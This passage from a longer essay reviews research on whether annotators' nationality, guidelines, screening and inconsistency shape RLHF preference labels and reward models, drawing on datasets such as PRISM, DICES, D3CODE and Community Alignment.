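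Screen layout can also affect the labels. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators reported more hate speech and more offensive language in tweets when the two questions appeared on separate screens. A company could therefore change the labels it collects without changing its written guidelines.

### How much room written principles leave

A longer list of principles doesn't necessarily leave annotators with less to decide, because principles can conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure the room that remains. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public voted on rules for a chatbot. The project's organisers had supplied these 21 to start the discussion. Examples are that the AI "should be as helpful to the user as possible" and "should not endorse torture,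 slavery, or cruelty". Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better fitted each principle. They then sorted the pairs into three types:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

The analysis covered 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or had no bearing on the choice.

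The human label went against the consensus in 28.9% of the relevant Anthropic pairs and 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary. That word seems too strong, because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had asked its annotators to use their own understanding of harm. The consensus is also GPT-4o's reading of the principles. When GPT-4o chose the better answer, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows the model's consistency with its own reading. Some of the human disagreements with the consensus must be noise, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

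Conflicts between principles show more clearly what annotators do when the principles don't settle the matter. In Anthropic's data, annotators sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they didn't side with any principle every time. They usually sided against being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect in a dataset about avoiding harm.

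The question asked also affects which principles the labels favour. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is more helpful, which is safer and which is better overall. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how strongly each set of labels favoured them. Compared with the overall ranking, the helpfulness ranking reversed the order of 26% of pairs of principles, and the safety ranking reversed 32%.

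Reward models trained on the human labels reproduced the annotators' priorities fairly well, reversing the order of 14% to 21% of pairs of principles. The chatbots trained with those reward models did much worse. On Anthropic's data, a small Llama model reversed 71% of pairs and a Mistral model 44%, which was hardly different from before the training. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to pass on how people use their discretion.

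Their test of the chatbots is less convincing than their test of the reward models. They asked each chatbot which of two answers was better, although it was trained to write answers rather than judge them. The Llama model went against the consensus 67% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been bad at comparing answers.

### Sensitive topics

In its guidelines for InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to mark down answers that denigrate "members of certain groups", give bad advice or promote illegal activity. The published excerpt doesn't specify which groups or whose laws. Growing cannabis at home, for example, is legal in some American states but a serious crime in the Philippines. A Filipino annotator judging advice on how to do it could reasonably apply Philippine law, American law or the law of wherever the user seems to live.

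For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI gave annotators a definition ("rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable") and a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 1 covered text that "could be considered toxic by some people", so annotators using it were partly predicting how others would react. An annotator in Dhaka would have to imagine who those people were, and might well think of American users.

Annotation vendors also have their own rules, such as the leaked Surge AI "safety guidelines" that Futurism reported on. Brookings' *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* argues that such rules impose Western ideals on workers elsewhere, who have to fit what they read into rigid categories. If so, the guidelines reduce the influence of annotators' own values and increase the influence of whoever wrote the categories. Hiring more Kenyan or Filipino annotators would then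 do little to bring their judgment into the model.

Instructions can also draw out annotators' personal views. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked annotators to judge fairness from their own social position and to reflect on how it affected their view. Some became more aware of what they might be missing, and some revised their judgments. Others found the exercise emotionally demanding and put less effort into it. These results come from interviews and written reflections, so they don't show how many labels would change, but they suggest that annotators who label quickly under ordinary guidelines may leave out considerations they would raise if asked.

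### Checking the work and guessing what the client wants

A common way to check labels is to hide test items with preset answers among the real ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), researchers recruited 90 people through the website Prolific. Each person judged nine preference pairs, including two tests, and earned a bonus for getting both tests right.

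The researchers used a reward model to choose the test pairs, picking those where it gave one answer a more than 99.99% chance of being preferred. Reward models learn from earlier preference data, so new annotators earned the bonus by agreeing with older labels. Such lopsided pairs probably penalise careless annotators more than those with unusual tastes, but pairs with a less obvious preference would penalise both.

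Other projects compare annotators with one another. *DialGuide* (2022), a project on making chatbots follow developers' guidelines, hired native English speakers and regularly removed those who agreed poorly with the rest or failed manual checks. This raises agreement whether the people removed were careless or just had different preferences. If eight of ten annotators prefer answer A and two prefer B, a randomly chosen pair agrees 64% of the time. Removing the two raises that to 100%, even though no one's preference has changed.

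Removing annotators who are inconsistent, rather than those who disagree with others, is fairer to minorities, but it can still change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent annotators, average harm ratings changed by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Annotators can have a reason to guess what an American client wants. Filipino freelancers on Remotasks, for example, depended on reviewers in the United States for their pay. How often annotators guess this way is unknown. The freelancers' published complaints are about rejected work and missing pay, not how they chose between answers.

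People adjust their answers when they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants overrode their own judgments to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. But those participants were promoting their own norms, which is different from guessing which norms a client wants.

### Two explanations for high agreement

When annotators from several countries agree, they may share the relevant values, or the company may have trained them to apply the same standard. The hate speech experiment suggests that training is the likelier explanation when guidelines are detailed. Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so those with detailed guidelines presumably held views as varied as the others.

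A comparison between companies weakly supports the same conclusion. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI, which screened for agreement, and 63% for Anthropic, which did not. But the companies used different prompts and answers, and the two figures may not measure agreement between the same kinds of people.

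Shared values explain agreement among annotators better than the guidelines do when the guidelines are sparse and the case is extreme. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful, while their views on sexually explicit language varied widely. Annotators don't need a guideline to reject praise for a massacre, so a dataset full of such cases would show high agreement but reveal almost nothing about the effect of the guidelines or the annotators' backgrounds.

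The agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time. That would happen if each annotator applied OpenAI's standard correctly 84% of the time and slipped at random otherwise, since two such annotators agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16². It would also happen if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Better training would fix the random slips. But an even split could come from a lasting difference in values, and more training would then make the labels agree without changing the annotators' values.

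A company could learn more about its guidelines' influence by asking its trained annotators to relabel the same pairs by personal preference. If agreement among them fell sharply, the guidelines had been producing it. If it barely changed, the annotators either shared the standard from the start or had come to accept it. The company could distinguish these two explanations only with labels collected before the annotators were trained.

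## Do annotators from different countries prefer different answers?

They do, but people within one country usually differ from each other more than countries do. Most of the evidence comes from studies that gave annotators little or no guidance, so it shows their preferences before company guidelines narrow them.

### PRISM: ratings without guidelines

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of nationalities. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, paid them £9 an hour, and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. They deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

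Each person filled in a survey and then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't determine the ratings.

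Where people came from affected what they talked about. Americans, for example, raised abortion more often than people from any other region. This makes models harder to compare, since people in one region may rate a model badly only because it is weak on the topics they favour. To reduce this problem, the researchers ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had all held the same mix of conversation types.

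The rankings still differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

These shifts are weaker evidence than they look. When the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people each, regardless of country, they found so much noise that the top ten models were nearly tied. When models are that close, a slight change in ratings can move one several places. The American and British samples had quotas of at least 300 people each, which left about 900 places for everyone else, so the African and Asian rankings probably come from groups not much larger than 100. The seven-place moves are also among the largest in a comparison of 21 models across many groups, where chance alone would produce some large moves.

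The subject of the conversation also mattered. The model Zephyr did very well on controversial subjects but not in the open-ended conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. People's ratings differed even when they typed almost the same question, as when fourteen people, seven religious and seven not, asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group picks a model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, as well as groups of 100 made up only of men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. The model each group rated highest on average counted as its choice, and the researchers checked how well that model suited everyone else.

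Small groups were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample liked less. All-male groups also served the whole sample worse than mixed groups of the same size. The models all-white groups picked got a slightly higher average rating from the whole sample than those mixed groups picked, but they suited non-white people worse.

The simulation compared groups within the United States and, separately, within the United Kingdom, so it doesn't show how Americans would fare if Filipinos chose for them.

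No model was the first choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most successful model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% if people had liked all four equally. Its chance against all 20 rivals at once could only be lower. Americans disagreed among themselves, so recruiting every annotator from one country wouldn't remove the disagreement.

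### Safety and offence

Each person in PRISM rated their own conversations, so the data rarely show how people from different countries judge the same text. Two datasets from teams led by Google researchers allow that comparison.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a dataset for which 173 annotators in the United States and India judged 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation received 60 to 70 sets of judgments on 24 criteria, and the researchers removed 13 annotators for poor work. Some of the conversations are mild. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, reprints one in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk if they don't want to. Annotators had to say whether that reply was unsafe for any reason.

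*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) looked for items that a majority in one group of countries would probably call unsafe while majorities elsewhere would not. Comparing Indian and American annotators in DICES, it found 130 such conversations, or 13% of the total. In 107 of these, only the Indian majority would probably call the conversation unsafe, and in the other 23, only the American majority would. Chance would have produced roughly equal numbers, so the Indian annotators were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. That difference could reflect culture, or how the two groups were recruited and how they read the questions.

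Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate on a five-point scale how offensive they found comments from social media. Half of them saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. Annotators from China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels from the rest.

Saakyan and colleagues found that 485 of 4,453 comments in D3CODE (11%) were probably offensive to the majority in only one of four groups of countries. They formed the groups using the work of political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy and tolerance.

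One comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how long it would take to wise up. None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. In another dataset, a comment congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of the 15 annotators from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of the five from secular countries with survival values.

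Such items made up 11% to 14% of four of the datasets and 3% of a fifth dataset. These figures depend heavily on the cutoff. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item if the probability of the split was above 50%. When they required a probability of 70%, the overall share fell to about 3%.

Chance can also produce such items when groups are small. Suppose two groups have three annotators each, and every annotator has the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe. About 17% of items would then pass the looser cutoff even with no cultural difference. Most groups in DICES and D3CODE were larger, so their error should be smaller, but it won't be zero.

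### How large is the country effect?

Saakyan and colleagues also compared the effect of culture with the differences between individuals. Out of 1,062 candidate studies, they found only eight datasets that recorded both where annotators came from and their demographics. They analysed each with a multilevel model, which splits a rating into parts:

rating = overall average + annotator's general leaning + item's general severity + remainder

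Some annotators are generally stricter than others. The researchers first measured how much this strictness varied, then checked how much of the variation was explained by the annotator's cultural zone, such as Latin America or the Confucian countries.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Explained by cultural zone | Explained by age, gender and, if recorded, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | safety of chatbot answers | 1.4% | 2.7% |
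| DICES | safety of chatbot answers | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| D3CODE | offensive comments | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| NLPositionality | hate speech | 1.7% (not significant) | 10.5% (not significant) |
| Average of all eight | | 5.1% | 5.3% |

Culture explained about 5% of the variation between annotators on average, and only 3.2% without one dataset on stereotypes in AI-generated images. In that dataset, annotators from each culture judged different images, so some of the apparent cultural difference may come from the images. NLPositionality, on the other hand, had little chance of showing an effect of culture, because 97% of its annotators came from a single cultural zone.

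If the difference between two equally large groups explains 5% of the variation in strictness, a randomly chosen person from the stricter group will be stricter than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 63% of the time. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50%. The same calculation gives about 66% for the DICES figure and about 57% for PRISM.

Cultural zone has a small effect that age and gender don't fully explain. It still improved the predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics.

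The 5% figure measures general strictness, so it is an imperfect guide to how country affects preference pairs. If Indian annotators rate every answer as slightly less safe than Americans do, both groups will still choose the same answer from a pair, and the difference will never reach a reward model. A group's objection to particular content, like the comment on the Catholic Church, would change its choice, but the 5% figure doesn't include such reactions. The effect of country on preference pairs could therefore be smaller or larger than 5%.

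*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between nationalities. The study gave 550 annotators 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. Each dilemma offered two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. In one, a manager who is frightened of layoffs can either admit it to an equally frightened team or hide it, and 90% favoured hiding it.

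Annotators from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Those from England and the United States chose the assertive action 49% of the time, compared with 46% for those from elsewhere. The widest gap was on regulating emotions, with 50% in England and 46% in the United States. Rates were also similar across age groups and between men and women.

But only about 7% of the ratings came from outside England and the United States, so this mostly compares two countries that share a language and much else. The percentages are also averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If the English favoured confrontation at work and the Americans favoured it in the family, both could get the same score for assertiveness. I think the result is some evidence against broad national temperaments, but very little evidence against national differences on particular questions.

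### Are the answers on offer different enough?

Annotators can express a preference only if the answers differ on what they care about. Someone who is grieving may want a reply that mentions faith, but if every answer is secular, that person's choice will look like everyone else's.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, mostly in their own languages. They chose among four answers: a Llama model's default, two that expressed opposite values, and one balanced between those two.

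In each of the five countries, people's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular answers, and between survival and self-expression, and the distributions looked much the same across countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked similar because the prompts were everyday ones. Inglehart and Welzel derived their two scales from answers to questions about God, abortion and national pride, topics that rarely come up in everyday requests such as those for travel tips.

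This is good evidence that values vary more within countries than between them on ordinary requests. However, the main analysis excluded every case where a participant chose the default answer, and the countries differed most in how often participants chose it. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Indian annotators had the same preferences as Americans, about 72% of their choices would have to be random to bring the share down to 35%. Values may be part of the reason, since the default answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Tone or translation could be too, since a Llama model generated all the answers in English and professional translators translated them into the other languages.

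In ordinary preference data, annotators choose from a narrower range of answers than in this survey. Developers usually get the candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way with 21 models and had GPT-4o classify them. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

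PRISM has the same weakness, even though its opening answers came from different models. All 21 models in the Meta study leaned the same way in English, so some of the agreement between regions in PRISM may exist because the answers people chose between were similar.

The Meta researchers used the second method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators were instructed to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences differ on the same prompt.

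### Inconsistency and fatigue

Some of the differences in these datasets may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often rate an answer without having any opinion of it, or make one up on the spot. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 20% of the 683 pairs they found, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

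Annotators were also inconsistent in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing. When two prompts meant the same, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Random inconsistency in annotators' choices would make countries look more alike than they are. If 80% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer answer A, but a quarter of the choices in each country are random, the recorded shares would be 72.5% and 42.5%, a gap of 30 points instead of 40.

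In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, which helps explain why dropping the most inconsistent people flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. A country whose panel included more inconsistent annotators would look more tolerant of harm, even if its consistent annotators agreed with those elsewhere. Demographic and ideological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, which makes such an imbalance less likely, but inconsistency may still vary by country.

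The 13 points could also arise because strictness produces consistency, rather than the other way round. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering would remove some lenient people along with the careless ones, and some verdicts would flip because those lenient people's opinions were lost.

Tiredness and distress could also cause differences that look cultural. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful conditions shift what annotators reward. People who work under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels wouldn't cancel that out. If a team in Nairobi spent the morning reading violent text and a team in Ohio did not, their afternoon labels might differ because of that reading rather than because of culture.

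Working conditions may affect which answers annotators prefer, but this is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test it but report no measured effect, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. A company could test the hypothesis by comparing two teams in the same country under different working conditions.

### Which prompts divide countries?

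Country probably matters least for factual prompts. In PRISM's survey, people rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. When asked how important it was for an AI to reflect their values, they averaged 54 and disagreed widely. Annotators from different countries may still judge factual answers differently, but because of what they know rather than what they prefer. For example, a Brazilian is more likely to spot an error in an answer about Brazilian tax law.

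The evidence on style is limited. Across PRISM as a whole, people preferred longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question, and they disliked refusals, but these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that race had a strong effect on politeness ratings in a dataset called POPQUORN, while age and occupation affected ratings of offensiveness. This makes it plausible that people from different places also perceive tone differently, although race is not the same as country. The uneven popularity of Llama's default answer might be an example.

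Annotators' country clearly affects their safety judgments on a minority of items. The 11% in D3CODE is probably higher than the share for ordinary chatbot answers, because the researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and another 40% because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion.

Annotators from different countries disagree most sharply about religion and sexuality. People within the same country also disagree about these subjects, so a few annotators from each place can't represent national opinion. A company whose annotators all come from one country may not see the differences between countries. If everyone on the team is comfortable with jokes about the Church, their labels will agree and nobody will have a reason to review them.

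### Online panels are not nations

Nearly all these annotators read English and do paid tasks online. PRISM and D3CODE both required English, and Kirk and colleagues say PRISM's sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Community Alignment covers five languages, but its instructions and screening test were in English. Its Indian annotators were 69% male, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call. Meta's researchers warn against treating even the dataset's balanced subsets as fully representative.

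An Indian who passes such a filter probably has more in common with an American annotator than the average Indian does, so these studies may understate the differences between countries. The Meta survey of 15,000 people is the best check on this, because it used local languages and its sample matched each country's population by education and region. It found similar values across countries, but only on everyday prompts.

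Language can also distort the ratings. In D3CODE, annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said that they didn't understand about 6% of the comments. In sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours, the figure was about 2%. Annotators in Africa and East Asia are unlikely to have understood English-language internet arguments better, so some of them may have guessed rather than admit that they didn't understand a comment. Their guesses would then count as cultural differences.

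An unrepresentative panel is less of a problem for studying who shapes chatbots than it would be for an opinion poll. The annotators in OpenAI's early projects were also mostly graduates and worked in English, so they were probably more like a Prolific panel than like other people in their own countries.

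## Does the reward model change when the annotators change?

The reward model changes if the new annotators prefer different answers from the old ones, but most experiments that trained separate models on different groups' labels found only small differences between the models. No published study appears to have tested the effect of country in the most direct way, by keeping the answer pairs and guidelines fixed and changing only where the annotators live.

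### What pooling does to a disagreement

Suppose group A supplies 60% of the labels for one type of pair and chooses answer X over answer Y 90% of the time. Group B supplies the other 40% and chooses X 20% of the time. In the combined data, X wins 62% of the time (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%). The reward model therefore learns to score X about 0.49 higher than Y for every user, including those who share group B's taste.

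If the groups swap sizes, X's share falls to 48% and Y gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind and the guidelines are the same. The last column of this table assumes a starting model that gives X and Y equally often:

| Labels from group A | X's share of all choices | Score gap in X's favour | Ideal chatbot gives X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.99% |
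| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | under 0.01% |

The mix of annotators matters only in proportion to the disagreement between the groups:

X's share = B's rate + (A's share of labels) × (A's rate − B's rate)

Here the rates differ by 70 points, so moving 10% of the labels from B to A adds 7 points to X's share. If both groups chose X 80% of the time, the company could replace group B with people from group A and get the same reward model. If they chose it 80% and 70% of the time, X's margin would depend on the mix of annotators, but X would always win. Changing the annotators can reverse the winner only where the majorities in the two groups prefer different answers.

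This reasoning also assumes that nothing in the pair shows which group labelled it. If group A labelled only English prompts and group B only Tagalog ones, the reward model could learn to favour X in English and Y in Tagalog. It can't separate the groups when everyone labels the same English prompts.

### How a less valued answer can win

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each of the other answers.

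Training adjusts an answer's score until the average win rate the reward model predicts for it matches its win rate in the labels. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

The answer a reward model scores highest may not be the one most annotators like best. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score, even though most annotators prefer X. If annotators had never seen Z, X would have scored highest. The reward model therefore depends on which weaker answers the annotators saw, as well as on who the annotators were.

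Siththaranjan and colleagues give another example with only two options. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions and asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 1 point of value each from hearing about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 points per student on average. But 80% of the choices go against mentioning it, and each choice counts the same however much the annotator cares, so the reward model scores the answer without the grant 1.39 higher.

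Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone. Ordinary preference learning does rank answers by average value if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when one group feels strongly about particular answers, as low-income students do about the grant. Giving strong preferences more weight would help in this case, but it could also let people with extreme views control the ranking.

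Borda counts give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, the majority could make X win by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40%. Contract workers probably do this rarely, if ever. They would need to know how others were voting, and they would risk having their work rejected.

The Borda result assumes that labels are unlimited and that every pair of answers is compared equally often. Real preference data meets neither condition, so the result describes a tendency and doesn't predict a commercial reward model's exact scores.

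### Detecting disagreement in the labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range should be wide for an answer that some annotators would rate highly and others poorly. The researchers use these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, and attribute the rest to hidden context.

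A test of the method used Anthropic's preference data, where annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two together. The method detected the mixture without information on which standard applied to each label.

The ranges can also make a reward model less likely to favor harmful answers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers and, for each prompt, paired a harmful answer with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that ranked answers by the low end of their ranges did so 13% of the time, and was only 2 percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

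The two sets of labels in this experiment came from different questions, so the result is closer to an instruction effect than an annotator effect. A team drawn from several countries would probably lower r² by much less, because people in different countries agree on most pairs, while helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Neither a low r² nor a low agreement rate shows why annotators disagree.

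### InstructGPT's new and left-out annotators

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of the individuals who labelled the data. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy (± 0.4) and those of the left-out group with 69.6% (± 0.9).

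A 2.8-point drop in average accuracy can hide sharp disagreement on a small number of pairs. Suppose the left-out group agreed with the others on 93% of pairs. On the remaining 7%, the others preferred one answer by 70% to 30%, and the left-out group preferred the other by the same margin. Accuracy would fall by 40 points on those pairs and by 2.8 points overall. A chatbot trained on the left-out group's labels would then usually give the opposite answer in 7% of cases. Many tiny differences spread over all the pairs would produce the same drop, and we can't tell from the two accuracy figures which happened.

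OpenAI also hired new annotators who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. They hadn't taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original team. This is some evidence that screening doesn't account for most of the agreement within the original team.

Neither test provides much evidence about geography. The new annotators came from the same vendors, so they probably lived in much the same countries. The paper doesn't describe the five groups as divided by nationality, and if they were random, each would have contained a similar mix. If each were 60% from group A and 40% from group B, a reward model would predict the left-out group's labels as well as the labels it was trained on, even though A and B disagree sharply.

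The choice between GPT-3 and InstructGPT was also too easy to show much about how annotators' tastes differ. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so a new group would need very unusual preferences to reverse the result. Ouyang and colleagues call for tests with broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

### Training on one country's labels

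Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the effect of annotators' nationality in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. They trained separate copies of two existing reward models on PRISM ratings from each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They tested each copy on ratings from other people in the same country.

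| | Before training on the country's ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant model, average | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| Tülu 3 model, average | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| OpenAssistant model, Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Tülu 3 model, Mexico | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| OpenAssistant model, South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Tülu 3 model, South Africa | 63.4% | 61.5% |

The OpenAssistant model improved by 3.6 points on average, but it may not have learned national tastes. PRISM's short answers and conversations about values differ from the data behind the original model, so ratings from any country might have helped. The researchers didn't test the model trained on Mexican ratings on Chileans, or the reverse, which could have separated the two explanations. The larger, newer Tülu model gained only 0.3 points. If Mexicans had a strong shared taste that the original Tülu model lacked, and their ratings showed it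 clearly, the model would probably have improved by more than half a point in Mexico.

However, the samples are too small to rule out such a taste. Oh and colleagues included countries with just over 20 participants and used 15% of the people in each country for testing, so some accuracy figures may be based on three or four people. PRISM also had no guidelines and no shared set of prompts.

Oh and colleagues also tried training only on ratings that contradicted the original reward model. Average accuracy fell to 47% for the OpenAssistant model and 39% for Tülu, worse than guessing. The copies had largely learned to reverse the original model's judgments, including the many that people in the country shared. In the examples the researchers examined, mild contradictions often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation. Strong contradictions could be national preferences or mistakes, so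 the researchers give them less weight in their own method.

National values can reach a model when the training data is built to contain them. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with a survey of people's values in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn the survey answers into about 500,000 preference pairs. Each pair contains one reply that fits the respondent's stated values and one that takes a contrasting position.

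The researchers trained separate versions of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, training directly on the preference pairs without a reward model. They then gave the versions dilemmas, such as whether a manager should give everyone the same bonus or reward merit, and compared the answers with scores from a different study of national cultures. Training reduced the distance from the target country's scores by up to 27.7%. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values than the comparison models' replies.

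But no annotator chose between answers to produce this data. Language models wrote both replies to contrast in values, and the company guidelines that normally narrow annotators' choices did not apply. The human test also used 36 prompts on which the models differed most. Agarwal and colleagues' results therefore show that training can pass on national differences, but not how many remain in ordinary preference data.

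Models may learn little about annotators' values from ordinary preference data because the answers being compared are too similar. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and answers to try to move models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. Four common methods, including direct training on preference pairs and reinforcement learning, worked poorly. All four worked much better when the researchers replaced the answers with deliberately varied ones. If the company recruited annotators from more countries but kept offering them similar answers, the reward model would therefore change less than one might hope.

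### Training on other groups' labels

Studies of gender, politics and ethnicity come closer to a controlled experiment. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender. The ratings covered toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. Everyone saw the same short definitions of these terms, in English or German. The answers left plenty of room for disagreement because an uncensored model had written them, sometimes with instructions to reply as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

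Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities. This is direct evidence that country has little effect when annotators share definitions, but it covers only two wealthy Western countries and one subject.

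The researchers then trained separate versions of seven open models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness on scales from 0 to 1.

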